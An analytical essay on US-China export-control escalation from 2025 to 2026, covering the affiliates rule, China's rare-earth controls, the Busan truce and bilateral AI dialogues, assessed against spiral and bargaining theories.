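American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September and reached a framework agreement on the video app TikTok. Both governments imposed new measures before and after the meeting. On 12 September the United States put 23 Chinese companies on the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. China opened investigations into American analogue chips and chip policy the next day. The United States listed 11 more entities on 16 September. On 25 September China placed three American entities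 under export controls and three others on its Unreliable Entity List, which can bar companies from trading with or investing in China.

On 29 September, BIS announced the affiliates rule. Previously, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed entities would automatically face the same restrictions. BIS presented this as closing a loophole, and the Treasury had long applied a similar test in financial sanctions. The rule covered listed companies from every country, but China had more than 1,100 of them, and Cui estimates that the number of Chinese entities under restriction rose to many thousands. Some American firms could not tell whether their customers were affected and suspended transactions.

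China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely malicious in nature". On 30 September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Cui says the Dutch government acted under American pressure and cited the new rule, but the government said its reason was serious governance problems at the company. On 8 October the United States added 16 more Chinese entities to the list. By Cui's count, the United States had taken about 20 new measures against China since the Madrid talks.

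On 9 October the Chinese commerce ministry published seven announcements. They put more rare earths, the equipment for processing them, superhard materials, lithium batteries and artificial graphite under licence, and added 14 American entities to the Unreliable Entity List. The most important was Announcement No. 61, by which China for the first time applied its export controls to goods made and traded entirely abroad. It had three main parts:

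- A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain rare-earth products, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.
- The same applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.
- Companies that were at least half owned by entities on China's control lists would face the same restrictions as their owners.

The ministry also said it would review case by case any sales meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It justified this by saying that foreigners had passed Chinese rare earths to military users. Beijing thus defended its own extraterritorial rule by citing military use, an argument it calls a pretext when Washington makes it.

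### Who escalated?

Cui argues that China responded in kind. Each of the main parts of Announcement No. 61 has an American model. The American 50% ownership test was ten days old when China issued the announcement. The United States has controlled some goods made abroad with its technology since 1959, and in October 2022 it set the permitted share of American content at zero for certain advanced goods going to China. Cui adds that China controls about 900 kinds of goods and the United States more than 3,000, and that China's control list had 82 names, 74 of them American. An ownership test applied to such a short list affects few companies.

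American officials said the controls came "out of the blue". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pointed out that they applied to every country and said China was taking on the world. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, also called them an escalation. He argued that the American equivalent would be to require a licence for every sale, anywhere, of a chip made with American technology, which the United States had never done.

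Cui counts how many companies and products each government restricts, and by that measure the American system is far larger. Doshi looks instead at how many buyers would need permission. By that measure China's step was unusually broad, because China processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and manufacturers everywhere use them. Doshi's comparison goes a little too far, because the 0.1% threshold applied to listed rare-earth products and not to every phone or car that contains one. Cui's count leaves out how much harm a short list can do if nobody else sells what is on it.

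The two versions also start at different points. Cui's begins with American tariffs in April and includes every listing since. In the American version, talks were going reasonably well until 9 October. In each version, the other government broke the peace, and each leaves something out. Cui says little about why rare-earth licences were so slow in the spring, and the American officials he quotes treated their listings as routine enforcement that should not have disturbed the talks.

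A senior American official told the *Financial Times* that China had used the affiliates rule as an excuse, because nobody could have drafted such complex regulations in two weeks. Cui concedes that the drafting took longer. China's Communist Party called in October 2019 for laws that would apply abroad, the Export Control Law of 2020 included such a clause, and regulations in force since December 2024 gave the commerce ministry the power it used. The timing supports both Cui and the official. China was on holiday from 1 to 8 October, so the ministry published its seven announcements on the first working day after the American rule's first full day in force.

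China's long preparation shows that the affiliates rule determined the timing of its step more than the content. It does not settle whether fear or ambition lay behind the controls, because a government that expects others to cut it off will prepare a means of retaliation, and so will one that wants a weapon for any future dispute.

American surprise is better evidence for a spiral. Chinese officials had repeatedly warned that they would respond, and they said they had told Washington in advance through a joint channel on export controls. The American trade representative said he was surprised. Cui believes both statements and suspects that American departments had not shared the message. Officials who saw the affiliates rule as a routine technical change had little reason to expect a large reaction. This is close to what Acemoglu and Wolitzky mean by a misunderstanding.

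### The threat and the truce

On 10 October Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". He also suggested he might not meet Xi as planned. American share prices fell sharply. Two days later he wrote that people should not worry about China and that it would all be fine. Even so, both countries began charging special port fees on each other's ships on 14 October.

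Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl, and dropped its threat of a 100% tariff. China suspended the controls of 9 October for a year, along with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and promised to buy more American soybeans. Both countries suspended their port fees. China kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its main chip controls.

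If fear alone had driven the autumn's escalation, a settlement this quick would be surprising, because neither government learned much from it about the other's intentions. Bargaining theory would lead one to expect such a settlement, since each government had found that the other could hurt it badly and made concessions to stop the harm. BIS had called the affiliates rule a matter of national security and then shelved it within six weeks, though American officials may have judged that a shortage of rare earths was the greater danger.

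The dispute did increase fear in one respect, because each government had now felt its dependence on the other and worked to reduce it. The Pentagon had already become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, in July 2025, after China's April controls. On 20 October Trump signed an agreement on critical minerals with Australia. These steps resemble China's drive for self-reliance in chips and follow the logic of Copeland's theory of trade expectations. They may also weaken the truce over time, since it depends on each country's ability to harm the other.

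### Lists, bills and countermeasures in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed on "strategic stability" in May 2026. Within weeks, the American government added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", whose main legal effect is to bar those listed from Pentagon contracts. China responded on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use items to ten American entities, including the motor maker Aveox, and excluding the products of 46 American companies from Chinese government purchasing.

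When asked about this three days later, the commerce ministry said that the American list had seriously harmed Chinese companies and that China "has no choice but to take countermeasures" (MOFCOM, 2026). It added that all the American companies did military work, cited non-proliferation as another reason, and ended with an appeal to uphold strategic stability. China had answered the American list and purchasing ban with its own, and had chosen companies that probably sold little to the Chinese state. The ministry was showing that China would retaliate against American measures, while keeping its response limited enough to protect the truce.

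*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators in Congress were separately set to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as Washington does, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

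Members of both parties who backed these bills were trying to tighten rules that Trump had loosened, above all by allowing sales of the H200, so they were reacting to their own president at least as much as to China. Chinese officials may find this difference hard to see, or it may not matter much to them, since a law would restrict Chinese buyers whatever prompted it.

Later in July, American officials reportedly considered sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, and Washington imposed an additional 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods. China's commerce ministry called the threatened sanctions a typical example of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry asked for talks on the tariff and reserved the right to respond. Its language was stronger than in June, but it took less action.

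### "Small yard, high fence"

American officials have tried several times to persuade Beijing that their aims are limited. "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's main attempt. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan said that the chip controls were "tailored measures" and not, as Beijing claimed, a "technology blockade". He said they covered a narrow range of technology and did not affect most trade.

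Sullivan's promise of a "small yard" could have reassured Beijing only if the controls had stayed narrow. Six months after his speech, BIS extended them to slower chips. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, complained in March 2024 that the United States had not kept its promises and was constantly lengthening its sanctions lists. Xi told Biden that November that "small yard, high fence" was not a policy for a major country.

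Sullivan never said how large the yard could become, so nobody could show that he had broken his word, and Beijing could not rely on it. An American government with wide ambitions could have given the same speech. A numerical limit, or a promise not to add new categories for some period, would have been more persuasive because it would have limited Washington's freedom to respond to the next chip.

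### Talks about AI under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks about AI. Their delegations met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of the technology separately from access to it, while Beijing considered the restrictions part of the subject.

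Biden and Xi did agree on one point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024: that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing included this in its own account of the meeting, so it was willing to endorse it publicly. Each government also accepted a limit on itself, though neither had shown any wish to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

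Sixteen days after the Lima statement, the United States issued its controls on high-bandwidth memory, and the next day China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony. This exchange is weak evidence that reassurance failed, because the statement was about nuclear accidents and Chinese anger over chips was about development. In the same conversation, Xi had named China's right to development as one of four red lines that Washington must not cross, and the statement did not address it.

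### The Washington summit and its aftermath

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced the most ambitious attempt so far. Officials had prepared it in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts in that article say the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

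Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

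Beijing responded positively but with restraint. It did not comment immediately on the White House's announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) later confirmed the agreement in a few sentences. The White House had announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. This small difference in wording fits the Chinese government's preference for talking about AI as a tool for the economy.

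American officials limited how much the agreement could reassure anyone. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and would cover methods for testing advanced models before release, but that competition would continue.

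The day before Bessent spoke, both governments extended the Busan truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to the same date while negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

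A week later, 52 days after the Washington summit, BIS issued the rule on remote access to chips. Bessent's department had helped write it. Someone in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington would discuss the dangers of AI while still taking every opportunity to restrict China's supply of computing power. Washington saw no contradiction, because it had promised only to talk about risks.

Beijing's next move is difficult to reconcile with a simple spiral. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return on 28 November, so it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, the trade researcher, called this "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use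 item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals for a full year in 2025, but then extended this gesture of goodwill by only two months. Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the short extension to the timetable of the trade truce. Beijing could still threaten to reinstate the ban while it waited for a deal.

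Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered another reason for China's restraint. She said that officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions inside the Trump administration, and that China needed to "stop this spiral of additional export controls" by working with Trump and the friendlier members of his team (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)). By "spiral" she meant a series of American measures. If she is right about Beijing's view, Chinese officials did not see the rule as proof of a single hostile purpose, and the suspicion that in theory drives a spiral was weaker that month than the ministries' statements suggest.

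### Which steps fit a spiral?

| Step | In favour of a spiral | Rival explanation | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, 2022–24 | Fear of China's military use of AI | A fixed aim of slowing advanced Chinese AI | Fixed aim |
| Chinese mineral controls, 2023–24 | Most came within days of new chip restrictions | Leverage, also used against Japan | Both |
| American stops on software and ethane, May 2025 | Alarm over rare earths | Pressure for licences, lifted after a deal | Bargaining |
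| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Officials misjudged how it would look in Beijing | Closing a loophole | Fixed aim |
| Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Reply to a rule that Beijing called malicious | Leverage prepared over several years | Both |
| Tariff threat and truce, October 2025 | Surprise and anger in Washington | Each side traded its measures away | Bargaining |
| Chinese countermeasures, June 2026 | Direct reply to the American list | Limited retaliation to set a price | Both |
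| Bills in Congress, 2026 | Fear of losing the lead | Opposition to Trump's chip sales | Domestic politics |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Fear of Chinese AI | Closing a gap in the 2022 rules | Fixed aim |
| Extended mineral suspension, November 2026 | None | Protecting the trade talks | Bargaining |

China usually reacted to American measures, but the United States seldom tightened its chip rules in reaction to Chinese ones. When Washington did reply quickly, in May and October 2025, it mostly used measures other than chip rules and withdrew them within weeks. In a spiral, each side escalates in reaction to the other, so the exchange of measures is at best half of one.

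The timing of China's measures is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because Washington acted so often. The United States took about 20 measures in the three and a half weeks after Madrid, so almost anything China did in that period would have closely followed one of them. The licences for antimony in August 2024 had no obvious American trigger, which suggests that China's mineral policy developed partly independently of American measures.

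A slower kind of spiral fits the American side better. On this account, American officials restrict exports because they fear China's growing ability in AI and chips rather than its countermeasures. China then works harder to make its own chips, and its progress alarms American officials again. The December 2024 rule is the best evidence for this, because one of its declared aims was to impair China's push for self-reliance, which earlier controls had made more urgent. But China had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014, and the United States had wanted to stay ahead for much longer. The controls probably sped up both efforts, but nobody can say by how much.

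The attempts at reassurance don't give a clean test because none of them offered Beijing the limit on chip controls it was asking for. Talks about nuclear weapons and AI accidents could lower the danger of a war neither government wants without making the controls look less hostile. The truce, which worked through threats and traded concessions, changed behaviour more than the talks did. Its main terms expire on 10 January 2027. If the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls both return then because trade talks have failed, that would look like a failure of bargaining. If one government brought back its measure while the other was still keeping to the truce, that would be harder to explain without fear or a fixed aim.
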